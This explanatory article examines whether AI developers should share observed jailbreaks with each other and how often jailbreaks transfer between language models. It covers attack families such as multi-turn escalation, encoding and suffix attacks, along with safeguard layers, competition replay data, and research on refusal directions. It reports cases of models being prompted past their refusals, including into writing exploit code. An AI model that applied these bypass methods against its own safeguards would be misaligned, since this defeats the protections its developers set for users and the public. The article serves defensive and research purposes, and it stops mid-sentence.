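# Sharing observed jailbreaks between AI developers, and how attacks transfer between models

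## What does it mean for one AI developer to share a jailbreak with another?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help its developer meant it to refuse. The targets are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. Developers try to prevent these models from helping anyone do things like build a chemical weapon or break into a power company's network, but none has fully succeeded. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

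Some jailbreaks that work on one company's model also work on its competitors' models, so a developer that spots such a jailbreak knows something its competitors could use to protect their own systems. Sharing the jailbreak means passing on some of that knowledge, from a one-line warning to the full text of the attack. Attackers already teach each other, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

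### What counts as a jailbreak

*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on jailbreaks and defences, defines a jailbreak formally. An attacker starts with a harmful request $P_{harm}$ that a model $M$ would normally refuse, and applies a transformation $T$ to produce the jailbreak prompt $P_j = T(P_{harm})$. The model then returns an answer $R = M(P_j)$. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, which returns only true or false, finds that $R$ fulfils the intent of $P_{harm}$. The judge assesses $R$ against the original request rather than $P_j$ because the transformation may have obscured the intent. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes. It depends on the judge, so two companies that grade differently can disagree about whether a given jailbreak works.

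*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts the transformations into seven families: impersonation and fictional scenarios, privilege escalation, persuasion, overloading the model's attention, encoding and obfuscation, setting the model's goals against each other, and data poisoning. An attack can also span a whole conversation. Microsoft described one such technique, Crescendo, in 2024. It starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the forbidden one. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, Microsoft found that it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

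Some definitions are wider. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, also covers changes to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An outsider needs a copy of the weights to change them, and for most leading commercial models only the developer has one, so developers mainly have prompts to tell each other about.

Jailbreaking a model is different from stealing it. A jailbreak gets answers from a model that still runs on its developer's computers. Stealing a model means taking its weights or training a copy on its answers, a method the industry calls adversarial distillation. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit through which large developers share safety information, treats the two separately. Its page *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks under vulnerabilities and unauthorised access to models under threats, and its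 *Publications* include a brief on distillation alone.

People more often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, complained that he kept seeing people use one term when they meant the other. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of an AI that, while helping a user with a task, opens a web page where an attacker has planted instructions. OpenAI defines the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI. So the user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak, is typically the victim of a prompt injection.

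### The layers a jailbreak has to pass

Safeguards are all the measures a developer takes against misuse. Anthropic lists safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring as safeguards for Claude Fable 5, the model it released in June 2026.

Safety training (or refusal training) changes the model itself, so that it declines dangerous requests. A safety classifier is a separate AI system, usually a smaller one, that reads the user's request or the model's answer and blocks what looks dangerous. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Kumari reports that OpenAI is developing classifiers that monitor a model's internal signals while it writes and can cut the answer off. In an older Anthropic test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, classifiers lowered the attack success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent.

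Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin, because an attacker who gets only slightly past the classifier obtains material the company blocked out of caution rather than the dangerous material.

Account controls let a developer decide who can use which version of a model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners had access to it at launch. The last measure is offline monitoring, in which the developer searches past conversations for patterns of misuse.

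A prompt can get past a model's refusal training and still be blocked by a separate classifier. After a jailbreaker known as Pliny posted an alleged bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic replied that it had found no evidence of anyone getting past its strongest safeguards to genuinely dangerous content. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* attributes the dispute to the difference between getting past a model's refusals and defeating the separate classifier. A prompt that gets past refusal training but not Anthropic's classifier could be a more serious problem for another developer, which might not have such a classifier.

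### How a developer comes to see one

An observed jailbreak is one that turns up in real use or in an outside report, rather than in the developer's own testing.

Flagged conversations are the most direct source of observed jailbreaks, but a jailbreak that worked is by definition one that the live classifiers missed. The developer is more likely to find it afterwards, through offline monitoring or the failed attempts that led up to it. Investigators can also start from an abusive account and work back to the prompts. OpenAI publishes reports on operations it has disrupted, and Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists several of these reports, including one on a covert Iranian influence operation. Plenty of misuse needs no jailbreak, but when there was one, investigators see what somebody wanted it for as well as how it worked.

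Outsiders also report jailbreaks to developers. Anyone can submit a suspected cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 to Anthropic through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of what he considered egregiously harmful answers, but he says he received only an automated reply. Companies that specialise in testing collect techniques in large numbers. Gray Swan (2026), for example, runs public jailbreak challenges and says its community has more than 23,000 people. Other jailbreakers post their findings on X, where the developer and would-be attackers see them at the same time.

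Sometimes the person who finds a jailbreak works for another developer. Researchers at Amazon, which builds its own models, found a way to prompt Anthropic's Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government became aware of their report, it put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after launch. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. Anthropic classed the jailbreak as minor, saying that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was assessing a flaw in its own product, but others can repeat its comparison with named public models.

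### Universal and transferable

A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests on one model, while a transferable jailbreak works on models other than the one it was found on (the source model). People confuse the two, perhaps because both terms sound like "works everywhere".

Suppose three bookshops each have a chatbot that must not spoil any plots. A customer finds an odd way of asking that makes the first shop's chatbot give away the ending of any book in stock, but it fails at the other two shops. This jailbreak is universal because it works for every book, but it does not transfer. Another customer finds a phrasing that gets all three chatbots to name the murderer in one particular detective novel and does not work for any other book. That jailbreak transfers, though it is far from universal.

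In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that a user can rely on through the many exchanges a harmful project takes. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes combining more than 60 publicly documented techniques in different ways and running 1,500 of the resulting attacks against each of four models. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. We can't tell from these per-model counts how many of the Grok jailbreaks would also have worked on Gemini, which we would need to know to measure transfer.

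Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks treats universality as the number of distinct targets and tasks on which a technique works. The FMF has since published a scale whose score for scope runs from a single action to unrelated kinds of attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Neither scale has a score for the number of models affected, so a narrow jailbreak that worked on five companies' models could rate low on both, even though all five companies would want to know about it.

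### What there is to share

The developer that found the jailbreak (company A) can share different amounts of detail about it with another developer (company B). The table lists what company A can share, from least to most specific.

| What A can send | What it contains | What B can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A warning | The news that somebody got past safeguards in a certain area | Search its own logs in that area |
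| A description of the technique | The family and the general mechanism, without the wording | Have its testers rebuild the attack and try it |
| The full prompt | The exact text | Run it on its own model at once |
| Labelled conversations | Many exchanges, each marked as an attack or as harmless | Train and test a classifier |
| A fix | The classifier, filter or training data that stopped the attack at A | Adapt it to its own safeguards |
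| Details of the account | Identifiers and habits of the person behind the attack | Look for the same person among its own users |

Anyone who intercepted the full prompt or the labelled conversations would have a working attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let outside researchers describe a jailbreak publicly at a high level once the developer has had time to fix it, but would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. Developers already share more than descriptions with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 mentions that its members have exchanged whole repositories of jailbreaks. Even a small sample may be worth sending. Barton-Cooper and Gleave contend that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, though Google has argued that such fixes take long-term work across several disciplines.

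### From company A to company B

Suppose a user of company A's chatbot finds a way of framing requests that gets real help with breaking into networks. Company A may never share this jailbreak with other developers, because it may never notice it. Its classifiers let the conversation through, and if an outsider reports the jailbreak, the report may go unread.

Suppose A's monitoring detects the jailbreak a week later. An analyst then has to decide how serious it is. The industry had no common scale for this until recently, and the FMF's is a first version, open for comments until 21 December 2026. B won't hear about the jailbreak if the analyst files it as minor and A only patches its own model, or if nobody at A realizes that it might work on other models. Checking whether it does takes extra effort, and probing a competitor's model for harmful answers may break that competitor's usage policy.

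Then it goes to the managers and lawyers. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, that sharing loses its value quickly when participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. B cannot count on hearing from the finder either. If the jailbreak reached A through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, the finder has probably signed a confidentiality agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether such agreements allow the finder to tell another company.

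Even if A does send something, B may not be able to use it. A vague warning gives B nothing to test, and a thousand unsorted prompts make it hard to find the one that matters. The Frontier Model Forum describes both problems, and adds that the information may get lost because nobody at B is responsible for receiving it.

Suppose it does reach the right engineer at B, who runs the prompt once and gets a refusal. That proves little, because models can answer the same prompt differently on different tries, and *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) points out that attackers can easily modify a prompt to get around a fixed defence. An engineer who stops there may close the case wrongly. If further testing produces the harmful answer, B has to weigh the drawbacks of a fix. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flags more harmless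 requests during ordinary coding and debugging. B might decide that its customers would not accept that, or that its own rules allow the behaviour anyway. And if B has published its model's weights, it cannot patch the copies that other people have already downloaded.

Whether sharing is worth the trouble depends first on how often A's jailbreak would have worked on B's model, and why. If it often would have, harder questions follow. What could A send that would help B's engineers more than it would help an attacker who got hold of it? Who decides which jailbreaks are serious enough to pass on? Why would A spend staff time making a competitor's product safer, and would the law allow it?

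## How often does a jailbreak found on one model work on another?

How often an attack transfers depends mostly on the two models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) replayed successful attacks across 15 models. Attacks that had beaten the best-defended model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, worked on each of the others 44 to 81 percent of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba and one of the weakest in the test, worked on Opus 0 percent of the time. These attacks were prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. Much of the evidence on transfer has a similar mismatch, so a study's design matters as much as its main result.

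### The transfer rate

The transfer rate from model A to model B is the probability that a jailbreak succeeds on B, given that it succeeded on A:

$$P(\text{success on } B \mid \text{success on } A)$$

Suppose testers have 200 prompts that succeed on model A. They run all 200 on model B, and 60 succeed. The transfer rate is 60/200, or 30 percent.

A 30 percent transfer rate from model A to model B doesn't by itself show that the attacks carried over. Suppose 25 percent of similar prompts that weren't first tested on A also work on B. Then about 50 of any 200 such prompts would have worked on B anyway. Choosing 200 that worked on A added only 10 successes, so most of the 30 percent reflects B's weakness. If only 2 percent of unselected prompts worked on B, prompts that worked on A would be fifteen times as likely to work on B as unselected ones.

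This baseline helps a developer judge whether a competitor's jailbreaks are worth having. If it is 2 percent, A's list would save B's engineers a lot of searching, but if it is 25 percent, they could find nearly as many vulnerabilities using attacks they collected themselves.

The transfer rate from model A to model B can also differ from the rate from B to A. If B is well defended, nearly all of the few prompts that jailbreak it may also work on A, even though most of the prompts that jailbreak A fail on B.

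### Since 2023

Zou, Wang and colleagues gave the best-known early demonstration of jailbreaks transferring between models in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They used open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, to search automatically for strings of characters that made the models comply with harmful requests. Some of these strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose internals the researchers could not see, so an attacker could prepare an attack on a closed model without using it.

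Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, expect exact copies of public prompts to work somewhat less well now, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely. They also note that Anthropic put classifiers around Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and that OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent several layers of defence that July. Davies attributes the big gains in robustness to targeted investment of this sort, in classifiers and extra safety training. More capable models also tend to be somewhat harder to break, but he considers that effect small by comparison.

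*SoK* (May 2026) measured how well 13 attack methods transfer between models, using prompts generated on four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two small open-weight models) and run on three open-weight targets with between 3 and 27 billion parameters. The most transferable method, LLM-Adaptive, succeeded on the targets 43 percent of the time on average. The median method succeeded 23 percent of the time, and the least transferable less than 4 percent.

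The 43 percent is not a transfer rate as defined above, because *SoK* counts every prompt that the method produced on the source model, including those that failed there. But *SoK* also reports a ratio that helps. If $\alpha$ is a method's success rate on the source and $\eta$ is the success rate of the same prompts on the target, the ratio is

$$\gamma = \frac{\eta}{\alpha}$$

The prompts that work on both models can't outnumber the prompts that work on the target, so $\gamma$ is an upper limit on the transfer rate. For LLM-Adaptive it averages 0.46, so on average at most about 46 percent of the prompts that worked on the source also worked on the target. For three other methods $\gamma$ is above 1, so it doesn't limit the transfer rate. Their prompts worked more often on the target than on the model they were written for, probably because the source was better defended.

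*SoK* directly attacked ten models, but not the three targets, so its table of direct attacks has no baseline for the targets. All three are also far smaller than the models behind the leading chatbots.

### Replaying attacks from competitions

In public competitions, people write attacks to win money, and organisers can replay those attacks on models the contestants never targeted. Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The contestants hid instructions in material such as emails, web pages and code that an AI agent would read while working for someone else. They had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, keep its final answer from revealing the attack.

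The organisers picked 2,679 of the 8,648 successful attacks, with at most nine for each pairing of model and scenario. They reran these on all 13 models and on two others that had not taken part. The table shows how well attacks from different source models transferred.

| Model the attacks had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% (rerun on itself) | 44–81% |
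| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

So attacks transfer mostly from well-defended models to weaker ones. The top row is based on only 44 attacks, because so few had succeeded against Opus, but its lowest figure is still far above any figure in the Opus column for attacks from another model.

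The share of the 2,679 attacks that worked ranged from 2.5 percent on Opus 4.5 to 53 percent on Qwen3 VL. These figures overstate transfer because they include attacks that had already beaten the model being tested. For Opus, 2.5 percent is about 67 successes, and at least 22 of those came from the 44 attacks that had already beaten it. Without those 44 attacks, its rate falls to about 1.7 percent at most. Google's Gemini 3 Pro is a better test of transfer because it had not been in the competition, so none of the attacks had been written for it. On that model, 16 percent of them worked. On the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45 percent did, so the transfer rate for one version of a model may be a poor guide to the rate for the next.

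Proven attacks succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 percent of the time, compared with 8.5 percent for all attempts on it during the competition. This suggests that proven attacks were about five times as effective as the average attempt. That probably exaggerates the benefit, since the attempts include half-finished drafts and the proven attacks include some that had already worked on Gemini.

Many attacks also failed when the organisers reran them on the model they had originally beaten. A model can look resistant because the attack is unreliable, so trying each attack only once will miss some transfer. But contestants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge may inflate their transfer figures.

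*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a larger contest, held in March and April 2025, with 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Some were direct attacks typed into a chat, which are closer to jailbreaks than indirect injections are. Again, attacks that beat robust models transferred best, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. But direct attacks succeeded 5.7 percent of the time, against 27.1 percent for indirect ones, so a transfer rate for indirect injections may not hold for jailbreaks.

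Even when few attacks transfer, success on one model can make success on another much more likely. *APort Vault* (2026) tested AI agents that authorise payments, again a different problem from jailbreaking, and replayed every attack on all 14 models. At three levels of the test, 83 of 2,809 attacks beat at least one model. Of these, 43 beat exactly one, and none beat more than five. These counts imply that an attack that had beaten one model had about a 9 percent chance of beating any given other model, while the average attack in the set had a chance of less than 0.4 percent. Success on one model therefore made success on another roughly 25 times as likely, compared with 1.2 times in the worked example, where the transfer rate was 30 percent.

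*APort Vault* also has a level where the prompt tells the agent to comply, and 13 attacks at that level succeeded against 13 of the 14 models. The study attributes this to the instruction rather than to the quality of the attacks, which makes it an extreme case of the baseline problem.

### Exact prompts and adapted techniques

All of these replays used exact prompts, but someone who hears about a jailbreak can also keep the idea and change the wording. If the exact prompt fails on a new model, that is only weak evidence that a reworded version would fail too.

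The 2026 competition's organisers found a group of 63 nearly identical successful attacks. The attacks share a template that presents the agent's situation as a simulation, and between them they worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Contestants had adjusted the wording to suit the task, so a test that replayed a single version everywhere would not reproduce all of these successes.

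*SoK* gives another view, because it also ran each method afresh against ten models. LLM-Adaptive and a method called CodeAttacker had similar average success rates, 58 and 55 percent. LLM-Adaptive succeeded at least 91 percent of the time on six models and at most 5 percent of the time on the other four. CodeAttacker succeeded between 28 and 80 percent of the time on all ten. *SoK* summarises this spread in an index. To compute it, add up a method's success rates on the ten models, work out each model's share $s_i$ of that total, and sum the squares of the shares:

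$$s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_{10}^2$$

The index is 0.1 if a method works equally well on all ten models and 1 if it works on only one. CodeAttacker scores 0.11 and LLM-Adaptive 0.16. A developer that observed CodeAttacker on its own model would have reason to warn all its competitors. A warning about LLM-Adaptive would be urgent for some competitors and pointless for others, and the developer might not know which.

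FAR.AI's leaderboard is the largest of these tests of techniques on current flagship models. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online communities. The blocks are 23 ways of framing a request, 21 additions that strengthen it, 17 ways of converting text into another form and 6 follow-up messages. The team usually wrote its own version of a public technique rather than copying the prompt.

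The building blocks combine in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker on the team chose another 500. They screened all 1,500 on each of four models with 40 harmful requests, then tested the promising ones with more requests. The full set had 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains. A combination counted as universal if it reached FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold in at least one domain.

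Random search found a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 for about $58 and one on Gemini 3.1 Pro for about $278. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one on either model with the same method would probably cost more than $14,000, if one exists. These prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and they measure how hard it is to break one model rather than how well attacks transfer.

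FAR.AI doesn't report a transfer rate, but its counts show that none of the 448 combinations that were universal on Grok was universal on Fable 5 or Sol. Some may still have worked on individual requests to those two models.

Grok and Gemini had much more overlap. Of the 500 hand-picked combinations, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini, so at least 116 must have been universal on both. For this set, the transfer rate was therefore at least 50 percent from Gemini to Grok and between 30 and 60 percent from Grok to Gemini. But 77 percent of the combinations were universal on Grok and 46 percent on Gemini, so the overlap could come entirely from two weak models failing independently. A combination might also have been universal for explosives on one model and for hacking on the other.

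Some individual techniques raised the success rate on both models and in every domain, while others helped only in some cases.

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The zero for Fable 5 and Sol therefore covers only attacks fixed in advance, and doesn't show what an attacker could do by repeatedly reworking a Grok jailbreak.

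### Bare models and full products

*SoK* measured transfer to open-weight models without separate classifiers. FAR.AI sent its attacks through the developers' interfaces, so the attacks also had to get past any classifiers the developers used.

Some comparisons don't separate a model's own resistance from the effect of safety classifiers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a safety index that tests proprietary models through their developers' services and open-weight models without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to imitate what a motivated attacker would face. But if a jailbreak works on the open-weight model and fails on the proprietary one, we can't tell whether the proprietary model resisted it or a classifier blocked it.

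A jailbreak's success rate on a bare model can't be converted into its rate on a product by subtracting a fixed percentage, because a safeguard can stop some attacks far more often than others. *SoK* tested the open-weight model Mistral 7B with an added classifier called Llama Guard. The classifier stopped 99 percent of the LLM-Adaptive attacks that had succeeded without it, but only 25 percent of those from another method, PAIR. A developer with Llama Guard in front of its model could nearly ignore a report of LLM-Adaptive attacks but would have to take a report of PAIR attacks seriously.

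The main public numbers for newer models come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In its tests of safeguards against biological misuse, 2.9 percent of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical misuse, the rates were 1.4 and 5.7 percent. In a public contest in November 2026, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3 percent against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

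These figures each describe a single model, so they can serve as rough baselines but not as transfer rates. They also understate how often repeated attempts succeed. iAfrica reports that the tracker found chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure. Even if attempts were independent, with attackers learning nothing from earlier ones, a 2.9 percent chance per attempt would give a better than even chance of at least one success in 24 attempts.

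### What counts as success

The measured transfer rate can change severalfold depending on how responses are graded. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) replayed attacks between four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models. The replays obtained harmful content 1.4 to 7.9 percent of the time, but they avoided a refusal 44 to 46 percent of the time on Gemma 3 and 14 to 18 percent on the more robust Gemma 4. A model can avoid refusing and still give a useless answer. The paper's first version reported the non-refusal rates as transfer success, which made transfer look common.

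FAR.AI's grader, by contrast, missed 24 percent of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the failed attempts when the researchers compared it with human labels on 600 responses. Its counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

### Jailbreaks from real use

The attacks in these studies came from automated methods, researchers or contestants, not from jailbreaks observed in real use. FAR.AI borrowed ideas from online communities where jailbreakers trade methods, but it rebuilt them and did not record whether anyone had used them to cause harm.

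Observed jailbreaks could transfer more or less often than those from the competitions. Someone who wants help with a crime may try several chatbots and keep whatever works on more than one, which would favour attacks that transfer. But a developer sees only the attacks that its monitoring catches or that somebody reports, and these may be the cruder ones. If the pattern from the competitions also holds for observed jailbreaks, the developers with the strongest safeguards see the attacks that would matter most to other developers, but get little useful information from them in return.

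Measuring how often observed jailbreaks transfer between companies' models would require attacks observed at several companies and permission to test them on each company's models. Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer in the competition only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. Only the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, received the complete set.

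## Why do jailbreaks transfer, and what stops them?

Two companies' models can share a weakness because the companies trained them on similar text and taught them to refuse in similar ways. The models can also process language in similar ways even if their training differed. One company may also have trained its model on the other's answers. These explanations overlap, since similar training tends to produce similar processing, but evidence for one isn't always evidence for the others.

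Researchers have tested the explanations on open-weight models, because the tests require looking inside a model or retraining it. The largest model tested has 70 billion parameters and dates from 2024. None of the experiments put a separate safety classifier in front of the model, so the results explain how a prompt gets past refusal training, but not a full product.

### Similar training

A developer first pretrains a language model on a huge body of text, then post-trains it to act as an assistant and refuse harmful requests. If models share weaknesses because they learned from the same text, the same jailbreaks should work on two models pretrained on identical text.

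In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this on 150 small models. For each of 25 collections of pretraining text, they took three models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order in which it sees the text. They gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, shuffling the examples differently each time. Then they ran each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on every model and checked whether the prompts that worked best on one model also worked best on another.

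| What the two models share | Correlation between their success rates, prompt by prompt | Chance that a prompt that nearly always works on one nearly always works on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75% |
| The same text, but separate runs | 0.811 | 61% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 59% |

Sharing the pretraining run made a large difference, much more than sharing the text, which had little effect. Even repeating a run with the same text and seed gave a correlation of only 0.844, because chips don't do arithmetic in exactly the same way every time and the small differences build up.

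The best attack also changed from run to run. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the one that worked best on a given model also worked best on a separate run of the same text in only 27 percent of pairs. That is far above the roughly 1 percent expected by chance, but a developer that learns which template is breaking a competitor's model still can't assume that the same template is its own biggest problem.

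The text mattered more for how often a model was jailbroken than for which prompts jailbroke it. It accounted for about half of the variation in the models' overall vulnerability, though the estimate is rough, with a range of 12 to 70 percent.

The experiment provides less evidence about refusal training, because both models in every pair learned to refuse from the same examples. This could be one reason models with nothing else in common still had a correlation of 0.779. Another is that some templates work well against almost any model and some requests are easy to refuse. Companies write their own refusal training, so their models may overlap less than these did.

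Chang and colleagues also counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, and their automated judge missed many refusals. The average success rate fell from 53 percent to 28 percent after they corrected for the judge's errors. None of the models had more than a billion parameters. Their finding about shared pretraining runs is the most likely to apply elsewhere. Two products built on the same open-weight model probably share most of their jailbreaks unless their developers have added very different safeguards.

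### Similar internal representations

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called representations, and updates them layer by layer until it can predict the next word. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) proposes that a jailbreak exploits a flaw in how a model represents a prompt. If so, models that represent prompts similarly should share the flaw.

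They tested this on 20 models from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, with between half a billion and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and ran each prompt ten times on every model. A judge scored each answer $r_j$ from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for full help with the harmful request. A jailbreak's strength on the source model is its average score:

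$$\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \text{score}(r_j)$$

For the target model, they instead used the highest of the ten scores and counted the jailbreak as a success if that score was at least 0.5. An attacker may need only one good answer, so a prompt that scores 0.9 once and 0 nine times is weak by the first measure but successful by the second. Such variation is common, and for nearly one in five prompts the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1.

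To measure how similar two models are, Angell and colleagues gave both of them the same 10,000 harmless prompts. They recorded each model's representation of the last token (a word or piece of a word) in every prompt, four fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt they then listed the 100 other prompts with the closest representations. If $G_A$ is the set of all such pairs of neighbours in model A, and $G_B$ is the set for model B, the similarity is

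$$\frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

If two models' 100-entry lists typically share 50 entries, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Few pairs scored above 0.5, which would require about 67 shared entries.

Finally, the researchers measured how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that worked on the target had a higher strength on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed. An AUROC of 0.5 means strength predicts no better than guessing, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. For each pair of models, they averaged the AUROC over both directions, with each model serving once as the source.

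Strength predicted success well for every pair of highly similar models and for some dissimilar pairs, so the prediction doesn't require high similarity. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 were that large. They form 15 pairs, four of them within a single family.

Models from the same family also share a developer, and often training data, so the comparison can't show that similar representations alone cause transfer. The AUROC measures how well strength ranks the jailbreaks, not how many succeed. If only five of the 10,329 prompts worked on a well-defended target, the AUROC could still be close to 1, provided those five were among the strongest on the source. A developer could therefore use strength to choose which jailbreaks to share first, but not to estimate how many would work on other models.

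### Attacks on the text and attacks on the internals

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks made in the input, such as text, can transfer between models, but attacks made on a model's internal representations generally don't unless the two models' representations line up very closely. If jailbreaks exploit similar representations, one might have expected attacks that change those representations directly to be the most likely to transfer.

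They first prove this for a simple network that turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$, a list of $H$ numbers, and then computes a weighted sum:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

A second network gives the same output for every input but stores its representations in different coordinates. Its representation is $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and its weights are $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is the matrix that converts between the coordinates. The two changes cancel out, so altering the input changes both networks' outputs identically.

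Now add an attack $\delta$ directly to the representation. The first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$, and these are usually different. If $Q$ is a random rotation, the attack is as likely to push the second network the wrong way as the right way. For the strongest attack of a given size, the effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, averages about

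$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With $H = 4{,}096$, the figure for Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 1.2 percent.

Input attacks transfer perfectly here only because the two networks compute exactly the same function, which no two companies' models do, so the experiments are better evidence. Gupta and colleagues attacked eight language models with soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed into a model in place of words. These mostly failed on other models, but soft prompts did transfer between 13 versions of one small Llama 3 model, all fine-tuned (trained further) from the same starting point. The versions' representations had a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means they point in the same direction, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

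This also explains why two studies from 2024 found that image jailbreaks did not transfer between models that accept both pictures and text, although text jailbreaks did. In the models that Gupta and colleagues tested, a separate component converts each picture into representations for the language model, and that component differs from model to model. A picture therefore acts more like a direct change to the model's internals. Text attacks developed on two of these models did transfer to some of the other 14, with success rates from 0 to 100 percent. Models that process pictures and text together from the start may behave differently.

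The results fit with those of Angell and colleagues because their similarity measure ignores coordinates and depends only on which prompts a model places near each other. Two maps of a town may use different grids but both show a café opposite the station. Directions to "the café opposite the station" work with either map, while a grid reference from one is useless on the other. Text is like the directions, since each model converts it into its own coordinates. Users of a commercial chatbot can send only inputs, so most observed jailbreaks are of the kind that can transfer.

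### What a transferable prompt does inside the model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked at how the text of a jailbreak changes a model's representations. They built on the discovery of a "refusal direction" by Arditi and colleagues in 2024. To find it, researchers average a model's representations of harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

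$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding $v$ to the model's representation of a harmless request makes the model refuse it, and subtracting $v$ from the representation of a harmful request makes the model more likely to comply.

Ball and colleagues studied suffixes, meaningless strings that an attacker adds to the end of a request. Using the automatic search from Zou and colleagues' 2023 study, they generated 10,000 for each of four models: Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 13B from 2023, and Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 3B from 2024. For each suffix they measured the push, meaning how far it moves a request's representation away from refusal:

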